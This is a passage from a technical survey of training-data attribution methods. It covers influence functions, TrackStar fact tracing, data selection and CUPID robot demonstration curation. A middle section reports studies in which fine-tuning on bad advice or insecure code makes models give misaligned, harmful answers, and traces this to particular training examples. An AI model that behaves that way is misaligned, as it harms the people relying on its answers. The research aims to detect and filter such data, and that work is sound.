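The paper didn't test these explanations separately. It argues that label errors are unlikely to be the only cause, because the passages TRAK selected had a much larger effect than the labelled ones.

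A later experiment supports the view that models learn many facts indirectly. *Under the Influence* describes a GPT-2-style model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested on facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact the model had learned, the researchers deleted the sentences that mentioned both entities, along with sentences that mentioned only one of them if that entity was fairly rare. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

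The first model answered correctly on 20.5 per cent, or about 660, of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia. The second model got 261 of these wrong and about 400 right. It also got some facts right that the first model had got wrong, so its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. The deletions may have missed unusual spellings and indirect references, and the questions were multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. Even so, it seems a model can often give the right answer without being trained on a sentence that connects the two entities.

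The researchers then used influence functions with a K-FAC approximation to study the facts that the second model had lost. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 19 per cent mentioned both entities and 66 per cent mentioned only one. For example, a sentence that mentions only Paris can score highly for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Such sentences may make the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital.

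The scores may also have missed some sentences that mattered, since deleting the relevant text did make the model lose these facts. TRAK wasn't part of this experiment. Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low MRR comes from the benchmark and not from a flaw in TRAK. Their removal test is good evidence that TRAK finds influential passages, but it doesn't show that so many direct statements deserved their low ranks.

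*Under the Influence* got clearer results for grammar. The researchers removed from the training data all the sentences they could find with a certain construction, and checked that the model then handled it less well. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30 per cent, but many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related, in the way that "the boy hurt his knee" also links a boy to a masculine pronoun.

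### From fine-tuning to a whole pretraining corpus

Fine-tuning a model on 1.5 million passages is a much smaller problem than pretraining a language model on billions or trillions of tokens. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reported the first attribution for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work on influence functions were image classifiers with 300 million parameters. The researchers found that EK-FAC gave estimates competitive with those of much slower iterative solvers.

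*Under the Influence* reports that inspection of the top-ranked documents suggested that influence came mainly from surface features of the text and less from its meaning. In larger models, the influential documents had a more abstract connection to the query. These observations describe the documents' content, and nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model to check the scores.

The method was also hard to apply to many queries. It compressed each query's gradients separately, so a new query required recomputing the gradients of all the training documents. The researchers therefore searched only a small sample of the pretraining data. With random projection, researchers can compute each document's projected gradient once, store it, and reuse it for every later query.

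Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used this advantage to search an entire pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, scored all 365 million passages of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion parameters. It processes each training passage and each query in the same way:

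1. Compute the gradient of the loss, summed over the tokens.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter.
3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix that describes which directions are common among the projected gradients.
5. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two results. Each contains a factor of R^(−1/2), so their product has R^(−1) in the middle, as in TRAK.

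**Optimiser correction.** Step 2 uses numbers already stored by the optimiser. Adam and Adafactor, two common optimisers, track the average squared gradient of each parameter and take smaller steps where it is large. Suppose the typical gradients of two parameters are 10 and 0.1, a passage's gradient is (10, 0.3), and a query's is (10, −0.3). Without the correction, the passage and query gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.998. Dividing each component by its parameter's typical gradient gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a similarity of −0.8. TRAK corrects the gradients only after projecting them, when a few parameters with very large gradients have already affected all the projected numbers.

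**A correction for the task.** The queries in a fact-tracing test share the same wording, such as "is located in the following country", and a large part of their gradients comes from this wording. TrackStar therefore computes R from a mixture of training gradients and query gradients:

R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train.

Chang and colleagues used λ = 0.99 for C4. At this value, the inverse shrinks the directions that most queries share, so the scores depend more on the particular fact.

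The normalisation in step 5 stops long passages from dominating the ranking. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. An irrelevant web page whose gradient has length 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.05 to the query's gradient gets a dot product of 5. A relevant sentence whose gradient has length 5 and a similarity of 0.6 gets 3, so the irrelevant page ranks higher. After normalisation, the scores are 0.05 for the page and 0.6 for the sentence.

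But normalisation can also favour very short texts. *Under the Influence* normalises gradients in the same way, and 22 per cent of its top-ranked sentences for facts had no finite verb. One was just "Buenos Aires, October 23." A single name makes up most of such a sentence, so it largely determines the gradient's direction.

### TrackStar's results

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with 5,415 facts as queries. On average, only 2.5 sentences stated a given fact.

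The tail-patch test estimates influence when retraining the model is impractical. It takes the finished model, trains it for one more step on a single retrieved sentence, and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. This change is averaged over the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact.

| Method | MRR | Change in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | not applicable | +0.52% |
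| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | +0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Plain dot product of projected gradients | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| The same, with normalisation | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| With normalisation and optimiser correction | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| With normalisation and R from training data | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |

BM25 and Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning, were the best at finding statements of the fact, but the examples TrackStar retrieved had at least twice as much effect on the model as theirs. TrackStar's examples even had more effect than the labelled statements.

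Small tests can overstate how well TRAK will search a large corpus. When Chang and colleagues used only 300 distractors, their version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, close to Park and colleagues' result. With 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001. A sentence that just made the top 1 per cent would rank about 3rd among 300 candidates but about 196,000th among 19.6 million, so a modest amount of noise can ruin a search of a large corpus.

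Most of this failure came from the lack of normalisation and from TRAK's output function, the log-odds of the correct token, used with a weight that applied to the whole passage instead of to each token. Chang and colleagues got better results from the gradient of the loss, even though Park and colleagues advise against linearising the loss. As with diffusion models, an output function that works well for classifiers may not suit another type of model.

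On the full C4 corpus, the differences were similar:

| Method | MRR | Change in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Dot product with optimiser correction | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| The same, with normalisation | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

TrackStar ranked 365 million passages, and for 51.5 per cent of the facts, at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, the results had almost stopped improving at 65,536 dimensions. For the 8-billion-parameter model they were still improving, but the researchers had run out of memory.

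The tail-patch test favours methods like TrackStar because the effect of one small training step depends mainly on the dot product of two gradients, as in TracIn, and gradient-based scores measure something very close to this. The test is therefore good evidence of how the finished model responds to a passage, but weaker evidence that the model learned the fact from that passage during pretraining. If the model learned a fact thoroughly early on, another training step may change little.

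Chang and colleagues examined the top ten passages that TrackStar retrieved for each fact. When a fact's two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 per cent of the retrieved passages stated the fact, and another 40 per cent matched at least part of one entity's name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed from the name's link to Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam.

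These examples fit Park and colleagues' idea that models combine facts and rely on patterns. But some results were just noise. For example, the top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was an ad for a podcast about comics. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with further training, so better models seem to depend more on passages that state the facts.

An engineer can use the same search to study wrong answers. Of 1,592 answers from the 8-billion-parameter model that were marked wrong, 28.5 per cent had a supporting passage in the top ten. Many of these answers were in fact right, so attribution had exposed a fault in the test set. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, but the test set listed only "comedian" as correct. For most of the other errors, the top passages only partly matched the query, which suggests that the model was guessing.

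### Choosing data for a target task

Engineers can also use attribution scores to choose training examples. *LESS* (2024) introduced a method for choosing instruction data, the example requests and responses that teach a language model to follow instructions. The user supplies a few examples of the target task, and the method selects training examples whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of the supplied examples.

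LESS works much like TrackStar without the matrix R. It projects the gradients, compares them by cosine similarity, and adjusts the training gradients to reflect the steps that Adam would take. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, so the gradients have far fewer entries even before projection.

With 5 per cent of the data, LESS beat random selection by 2 to 5 points for every model and task in the study. It often beat training on the full dataset, probably because much of the remaining 95 per cent was irrelevant or harmful to the target task. Someone training a model for many different tasks might still need that data.

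LESS more often selected examples that required the same kind of reasoning as the target, while methods that choose examples by their words or their representations in the model usually selected examples about the same topic. This conclusion comes from reading the selected examples.

*DsDm* (2024) selects pretraining data by searching for the subset that would give the best performance on the target tasks. It predicts that performance with datamodels, which it estimates using TRAK.

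With a linear datamodel, the best subset of a fixed size contains the documents with the highest weights, which makes the optimisation easy. If four documents have weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and −0.1 and the budget is two, DsDm selects the first two, with a predicted total of 0.5. This assumes that summing the weights still gives a good prediction for a subset very different from a random one.

The method therefore needs a direct test, which DsDm provides by training language models on the selected data. It reports that performance reliably improved on the target tasks, and also on tasks not used for selection, provided the target tasks resembled them. Earlier work on pretraining data had mostly used small models, as Chang and colleagues point out, so these gains may not carry over to the largest ones.

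LESS also found that data selected with one model can help train another, which would let several models share one gradient computation. Later work on harmful fine-tuning data suggests that this transfer has limits.

### Harmful behaviour from fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on wrong medical advice has a similar result.

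In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some bad examples cause more of this misalignment than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model, Qwen 3 32B, rated each answer from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers below 3 as misaligned.

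They computed the attribution scores as follows:

1. Generate ten answers to each question and subtract the average rating for that question from each answer's rating.
2. Use the results as weights to combine the gradients of the answers.
3. Project the gradients from each part of the model with a random matrix.
4. Compare the combined gradient with each training example's gradient by cosine similarity. A second version uses EK-FAC.

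If three answers to a question have ratings of 1, 4 and 7, their weights are −3, 0 and 3. Anything the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancels out. The remaining gradient reflects the difference between harmful and harmless answers.

Paulo and colleagues then removed 20 per cent of the examples and retrained the model 12 times, with different random seeds and data orders. The model trained on all the examples gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time.

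| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful text. It recognised all the examples as harmful, and its degree of confidence gave the ranking.

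Removing the flagged data and retraining changed the behaviour, while removing random data did not. The improvement was small because the remaining examples were also bad advice, and the model was still misaligned 40 per cent of the time. An engineer who knew that the whole dataset was harmful would discard all of it, so the result is more useful as evidence that the scores measure a real difference between examples that all look harmful.

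Training on separate tenths of the data gave larger differences. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The rate also mostly fell from one tenth to the next, so the ranking seems informative throughout, not only at the two ends. Part of the difference came from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20 per cent, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, instead of about 95.

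Computing the scores from the test questions could have made the results look better than they were. But using only half of the questions for the scores and all of them for testing gave the same pattern.

Scores from one model worked less well for another. When Paulo and colleagues used scores from Qwen or Llama models to choose OLMo's training examples, the effect on misalignment was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Two runs of the same model gave scores with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice and sometimes negative on career and educational advice. Reusing one model's scores for another saves computation, but an engineer should first check them by retraining the second model.

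The researchers also could not explain why certain examples mattered more. Influential examples were more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples for these qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence.

### Searching for a concept

An influence function applied to a single harmful answer may give high scores to training examples that relate to the wrong part of it. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied a model's answer about revenge that recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

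Concept Influence changes the output function. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". If a(x) is the list of activations for a text x, the new output is

f(x) = v · a(x),

which measures how strongly the trait is present. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

Kowal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmful and half harmless examples. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the model's "evil" score in every case. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make the model worse than training on everything. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

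They also tried a much simpler method, the Vector Filter, which ranks training examples by v · a(x) and needs no gradients. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161. It worked well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which had little obvious connection to evil behaviour.

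The same filter gave the best result on a real dataset. OASST1 is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, with harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training data | Harmfulness | Ability to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All English conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% according to the Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

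The filter removed most of the added harmfulness without any loss of ability. The absolute difference was small because even the full dataset made the model only slightly harmful. Still, a filter like this is worth trying on ordinary conversation data before computing gradients. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), cited by Paulo and colleagues, also found that filtering production datasets reduced misalignment after fine-tuning.

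*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses attribution scores to identify training examples that contribute to toxic output, then suppresses their influence during training. Earlier work had mostly removed such examples. Unlike many ways of reducing toxicity, IF-GUIDE doesn't need human judgements about which of two answers is better.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They give three reasons:

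- The product with the inverse Hessian is inevitably inaccurate at the size of a large language model.
- It is unclear whether fine-tuning has converged, as the theory requires.
- A change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

Li, Zhao and colleagues consider the third reason the most fundamental, because a better approximation wouldn't help.

Later experiments weaken the first reason. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, plain cosine similarity between gradients changed the misalignment rate almost as much as EK-FAC did, so an accurate inverse Hessian wasn't essential there. It sometimes matters, though. In *Under the Influence*, gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of three methods, while K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts.

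Ilyas and Engstrom's results for Gemma-2B give evidence both for and against the second reason. TRAK and EK-FAC failed on that model, as Li, Zhao and colleagues would expect, but MAGIC succeeded without assuming convergence. It is therefore possible to predict how training examples influence a language model in at least some cases where the usual approximations fail.

The third reason is partly a problem with the output function, since the loss on one answer can change while its meaning stays the same. Paulo and colleagues' weighted answers and Kowal and colleagues' concept directions measure the behaviour of interest more closely, and in both cases retraining changed that behaviour in the predicted direction. These results concern a general tendency over many questions and don't show that the scores can explain a single sentence.

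*DATE-LM* (2025) compares attribution methods on three practical tasks: selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased data, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and simple baselines without attribution were sometimes good enough. The results also depended heavily on the design of each test. In the fact-tracing task, for example, keyword search has an advantage unrelated to the model, because a passage that states a fact usually shares rare words with the query. *DATE-LM* tries to reduce this bias, as Yu and colleagues did with their distractors.

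## How does it choose demonstrations for imitation learning?

A robot can learn a task by copying recordings of people doing it, but some recordings make it more likely to fail. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used TRAK to estimate how each recording affects the robot's chance of completing the task. Training on the recordings it selected greatly improved success on three real-robot tasks whose data had a known fault. On one simulated task, removing almost any of the recordings made the robot perform worse.

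### Copying actions and completing tasks

A policy π is a model that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The state usually includes the robot's position and a camera image. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, often from a person steering the robot by remote control. Behaviour cloning trains the policy on demonstrations by supervised learning. It minimises the average loss ℓ(s, a) over every step of every demonstration, and this loss is low when the policy gives the demonstrated action a high probability.

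Users judge a robot by running the policy and checking whether it completes the task, not by this loss. Each run is a rollout, and its return R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The expected return J is the average return over all the rollouts the policy might produce. A policy that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has J = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Loss can be a poor predictor of success because a rollout is a long chain of actions. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A policy with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right completes the task 13 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent, that rises to 37 per cent. The success rate nearly triples, although an average over steps barely changes. A mistake can also take the robot into states that no demonstration covers, so there is no recorded action to compare with its own.

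Measuring influence on validation loss, the loss on demonstrations held out from training, only shows which training demonstrations help the policy predict what people do. If most people use a technique that the robot can't carry out reliably, most validation demonstrations will show that technique too, and the training demonstrations that teach it will get good scores. Some demonstrations can harm the policy even if every demonstration in the dataset ends in success.

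Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, defend using the validation loss to choose demonstrations, provided that the validation demonstrations show only the desired behaviour. Their method, QoQ, scores each training step by the highest similarity between its gradient and that of any validation step. They tested it on a simulated task of moving a drink can, with 100 successful and 100 failed recordings for training and ten successful ones for validation. The policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best competing method.

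That dataset contained outright failures, which are easier to recognise than successful demonstrations with subtle flaws. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested QoQ on a harder problem, choosing from 4,500 demonstrations of other tasks to help a robot learn ten new ones. QoQ did no better than random selection with either of two pre-trained policies (29.8 against 30.9 per cent, and 27.6 against 27.9 per cent). The validation loss can therefore identify plainly bad data, but choosing demonstrations that score well on it doesn't guarantee that the robot will perform better.

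### From actions to outcomes

CUPID measures influence on the expected return instead. It starts with the action influence, which describes how a demonstrated step (s, a) affects the probability of an action a′ that the policy took in state s′ during a rollout:

action influence = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a).

This is the ordinary influence formula with log π(a′ | s′) as the model output function and H as the Hessian of the behaviour-cloning loss. A positive value means the demonstrated step made the robot's action more likely, whether or not that action was good.

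The performance influence of a whole demonstration d uses the expected return as the output:

performance influence = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d),

where L(d) is the average loss over the T steps of the demonstration. The difficulty is ∇J. The return depends on friction, weight and everything else that determines what happens after an action, and nobody has a formula for all of that. The log-derivative identity, which reinforcement learning uses for the same purpose, avoids the problem:

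1. The expected return is the sum over possible rollouts r of p(r)R(r), where p(r) is the probability of the rollout. Changing the parameters changes how likely a rollout is but not its return, so ∇J is the sum of R(r)∇p(r).
2. Since ∇log p(r) = ∇p(r)/p(r), we can replace ∇p(r) with p(r)∇log p(r). The sum then becomes an average of R(r)∇log p(r) over the policy's own rollouts, which we can estimate by running the robot.
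3. The probability p(r) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the parameters. So ∇log p(r) is the sum of ∇log π(a′ | s′) over the steps of the rollout, and the unknown physics drops out.
4. Substituting this into the performance influence gives

performance influence = average over rollouts r of (R(r)/T) × (sum of all action influences of d on r).

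The inner sum pairs each rollout step with each demonstration step. For simplicity, the formula assumes that all recordings have the same length, but Agia and colleagues also derive a version for varying lengths.

The identity holds, for example, for a policy that makes a single choice, with a return of 1 for success and −1 for failure. If the policy succeeds with probability p, then J = 2p − 1, whose derivative with respect to p is 2. The identity gives p × 1 × (1/p) = 1 for success and (1 − p) × (−1) × (−1/(1 − p)) = 1 for failure, which also add up to 2.

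The whole method then works as follows:

1. Train a base policy on the available demonstrations.
2. Run it several times and record its states, its actions and whether it succeeded.
3. Compute the action influence of each demonstration step on each rollout step.
4. Add up the action influences for each demonstration, counting those on successful rollouts as positive and those on failed rollouts as negative.
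5. Remove the k demonstrations with the lowest totals, or add the k with the highest totals from a new collection.
6. Train a new policy on the result.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot made two rollouts, one success and one failure, and the training set contains two demonstrations, A and B. Each rollout and demonstration has two steps, so each demonstration-rollout pair has four action influences. For A and the successful rollout, they might be 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The table shows the sums for all pairs.

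| Demonstration | Sum for the success | Sum for the failure | Performance influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.4 | ½ × (1.2/2 − 0.4/2) = 0.20 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.8 | ½ × (0.8/2 − 1.8/2) = −0.25 |

CUPID would remove B first, because most of B's influence was on the actions that led to failure. Without the returns, B would look more important than A, because its influences add up to 2.6 and A's to 1.6. If we counted only the successful rollout, both demonstrations would look helpful.

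The training loss averages over demonstrations, so we divide by the number of demonstrations to estimate the effect of removing one. Removing B should raise J by about 0.25/2 = 0.125. Since J is twice the success rate minus one, the success rate should rise by about 6 percentage points.

### The output function for diffusion policies

Most of the experiments use diffusion policies, which generate actions the way image diffusion models generate pictures. These policies give only a bound on log π(a | s). The bound is related to the training loss, so the obvious substitute for log π(a | s) is the negative of that loss.

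Agia and colleagues found that this worked poorly, because the training steps with the most influence rarely resembled the rollout steps they were supposed to explain. They used D-TRAK's output function f instead, the squared length of the predicted noise, and estimated it from 64 random draws. The action influence then becomes

∇f(s′, a′)ᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f(s, a),

where G is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over all the training steps. They projected each gradient to 4,000 numbers. To save computation, they used a single trained policy and didn't average over several, although they expect that averaging would make the scores more accurate.

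The derivation above doesn't justify this substitution, because the squared length of the predicted noise isn't a log-probability. As with D-TRAK itself, the argument for it is mainly empirical. The scores may rank demonstrations well, but their size no longer estimates a change in the success rate. DAS has a more accurate output function, but the computation it needs grows with the number of values in the policy's output.

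### Mixed-quality demonstrations

The simulated experiments used three tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark for robot manipulation: Lift, Square and the two-armed Transport. Each has 300 demonstrations from several people, with labels for each person's skill. For the filtering experiments, Agia and colleagues trained a base policy on a random two thirds of the demonstrations and then removed some. For the selection experiments, they started with a random third and added some of the rest. CUPID could use 100 rollouts of the base policy. Each success rate comes from 500 further rollouts, 50 for each of the last ten checkpoints, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

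They compared CUPID with five alternatives:

- DemInf estimates the mutual information between states and actions, which is high when the actions are varied overall but predictable from the state. It needs no rollouts and can only filter existing data.
- Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to tell the states in successful rollouts from those in failed ones. It keeps demonstrations whose states look successful on average.
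- Success Similarity ranks demonstrations by how close their states are to those in successful rollouts.
- Random selection removes or adds demonstrations by chance.
- An oracle uses labels that the other methods can't see, such as the skill of each operator.

Demo-SCORE also used 100 rollouts, 25 from each of four checkpoints. Agia and colleagues reimplemented it from the published description, so its results may differ from those of the original code.

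They also tested CUPID-Quality, which gives equal weight to the performance influence and a second score. The second score penalises demonstrations with outlying action influences, on the assumption that these indicate erratic movements. This score does not depend on whether the rollouts succeeded.

The demonstrations DemInf selected had the best skill labels, but CUPID's policies matched or outperformed DemInf's. Skill also differed from usefulness when the oracle chose the data. As it filtered out the least skilled demonstrations, the average quality of the data rose, but success fell on two of the three tasks. Demo-SCORE and Success Similarity were relatively ineffective, probably because successful and failed rollouts pass through similar states in these tasks.

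CUPID-Quality had the highest success rates overall and beat the oracle in three of five comparisons. On Transport, its policy outperformed the official diffusion policy with less than 33 per cent of the 300 demonstrations and 10 per cent of the parameters. The two policies differ in model as well as data, but Agia and colleagues chose the smaller model because it performed about as well as the original, so its size is unlikely to explain the improvement.

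The benefit of filtering demonstrations depended heavily on the task. Lift was easy: the policy reached a 100 per cent success rate with all the data, and about 15 per cent of the demonstrations were enough. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate, even though the dataset contained the same mixture of skill levels. Agia and colleagues suggest that curation helps most on complex tasks that need precision. Three tasks are too few to confirm this, and a user can't yet tell from the dataset alone whether filtering will help.

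Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, tested their own implementation of CUPID on Square. They started with all 300 demonstrations and averaged the rankings from three independently trained policies, using 100 rollouts per policy. The table shows the success rates of the retrained policies. Training on all the demonstrations gave 79.7 per cent.

| Demonstrations kept | CUPID | Shortest demonstrations | Random |
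|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| 150 | 77.2% | 76.5% | 70.7% |
| 225 | 82.0% | 80.4% | 76.3% |

CUPID beat random selection by about 6 points at the two larger sizes, but neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each CUPID result comes from only three training runs, so a real benefit of this size would be hard to detect. With 225 demonstrations, the 95 per cent interval for the difference from using all the data runs from −1.5 to 6.1 points. Removing a well-chosen quarter of the data may therefore do no harm, which is slightly more encouraging than the original result.

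Keeping the shortest demonstrations (the table's second column) did almost as well as CUPID and needs no rollouts or gradients, while CUPID's three scoring policies took about 36 GPU-hours. On a task like this one, it therefore makes sense to try the shortest demonstrations first. The two methods don't just choose the same data, though, since CUPID's ranking had a correlation of only −0.14 with length.

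The real-robot version of this experiment was Figure-8, in which a Franka FR3 arm ties a rope into a figure-eight knot. The dataset has 160 demonstrations, divided equally between four levels of quality. The worst ones progress unevenly and include mistakes and repeated attempts. With a budget of 25 rollouts, CUPID improved on the base policy's success rate by 38 per cent, averaged over filtering and selection. CUPID-Quality did even better, as expected on a task where erratic movements do make a demonstration worse.

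### Brittle strategies and misleading backgrounds

The other two real tasks test whether CUPID can find faults that have nothing to do with how skilful a demonstration looks.

In TuckBox, the robot has to put a recycling bin under a shelf. Of the 120 demonstrations, 80 slide the bin into place and 40 pick it up and reposition it first. For the test, Agia and colleagues changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the camera can't see and which makes sliding unreliable. The base policy always tried to slide the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials, about as often as with the oracle's choice of data.

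Demo-SCORE couldn't run on this task because it needs at least one success to compare with the failures. DemInf and CUPID-Quality ran but didn't help. The pick-and-place demonstrations vary more than the sliding ones, so both methods rated them lower in quality, and the resulting policies still tended to slide.

CUPID's success here is hard to explain from its own derivation. If a policy always fails, J is −1, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and every demonstration's true performance influence is zero too. In the exact formula, the gradients of log π average to zero over the policy's own rollouts when all the returns are equal. CUPID's estimates probably don't cancel because they use the length of the predicted noise. In effect, they measure how strongly each demonstration supports the actions the robot took, and CUPID removes the demonstrations that most support failing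 actions. This rule is reasonable, but it is closer to a heuristic than to an estimate of the change in return.

In Bookshelf, the robot has to take a book off a shelf. If the book stands alone, the robot can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the robot has to pull vertically so that the second book doesn't fall. These are the 120 demonstrations:

| Position of the book | Background | Correct movement | Demonstrations |
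|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Under another book | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Under another book | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Each movement appears 60 times, but three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background are horizontal. A policy can therefore learn to pull horizontally whenever the background is white. In tests with a white background, the base policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded 44 per cent of the time. CUPID traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background. After it removed enough of these, the success rate rose to 84 per cent.

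Demo-SCORE used the same kind of evidence, but its classifier appears to have learned that stacked books are a sign of failure, because the failed rollouts contained a stacked book and many of the successful ones didn't. A filter based on this classifier discards demonstrations with stacked books, which are the ones the policy most needs. DemInf and CUPID-Quality wrongly favoured horizontal pulling because it varies less, and they brought almost no improvement.

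The quality score helped in the mixed-quality experiments but was misleading on both of these tasks. An engineer who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset has more reason to use CUPID without the quality score.

### How certain are results from 25 trials?

Each success rate on the real robot comes from 25 trials. Treating the trials as independent, we can compute 95 per cent intervals for the underlying success rates with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples:

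| Observed success rate | Successes in 25 trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (TuckBox, base policy) | 0 | 0–13% |
| 44% (Bookshelf, base policy) | 11 | 27–63% |
| 84% (Bookshelf and TuckBox, CUPID) | 21 | 65–94% |
| 88% (TuckBox, CUPID) | 22 | 70–96% |

The improvement on TuckBox is far too large to be due to chance. The 40-point improvement on Bookshelf has an interval of roughly 13 to 60 points, so there is good evidence of a benefit, but its size is uncertain. A difference of one or two successes between methods is very weak evidence that one is better. Scoring close to the oracle is also weak evidence of matching it, because two policies whose true success rates differ by 20 points could easily get similar results in 25 trials each.

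These intervals also leave out the variation between training runs. If Agia and colleagues had retrained each policy on the same data, its true success rate would probably have changed, and the size of that change can't be measured by running more trials of the original policy.

All three real tasks also had a fault that the researchers knew about or had introduced. This makes it possible to check whether CUPID removed the right demonstrations, but the results show less about how often ordinary datasets have a fault worth removing.

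### Using the selected data for another policy

CUPID's scores describe the policy that produced the rollouts. To test whether the selected data would help a different policy, Agia and colleagues used π0, a much larger model that Physical Intelligence had pre-trained on many robot tasks. Without computing new scores, they fine-tuned π0 with LoRA for 30,000 steps on the demonstrations selected for the diffusion policies on Figure-8 and TuckBox.

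Data selected by CUPID significantly improved π0's success rate on both tasks. Without curation, π0 couldn't complete either task reliably, so its broad pre-training hadn't taught it to ignore bad demonstrations. Data selected by CUPID-Quality again caused problems on TuckBox.

If this result holds more widely, an engineer could use a small policy to select data for a large one and save most of the computation. But transfer should be easiest in cases like these, because sliding a badly balanced bin is a poor strategy for any robot, and erratic demonstrations of a precise task are likely to harm any policy. Agia and colleagues warn that the selected data depends on the model. π0 started from a higher success rate than the diffusion policies, but after training on the same selected data it was level with them or slightly below.

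*ATHENA* (2026) computes influence scores directly for larger policies, and *TUCO* (2026) uses such scores to choose simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones.

### How many rollouts does it need?

CUPID uses a small sample of rollouts to estimate an average over all possible rollouts. Suppose a demonstration's true performance influence is 0.1, but its contribution varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 rollouts, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2, so even its sign is unreliable. The standard error falls to 0.1 with 100 rollouts and 0.05 with 400. Estimates of this type are noisy in reinforcement learning for the same reason.

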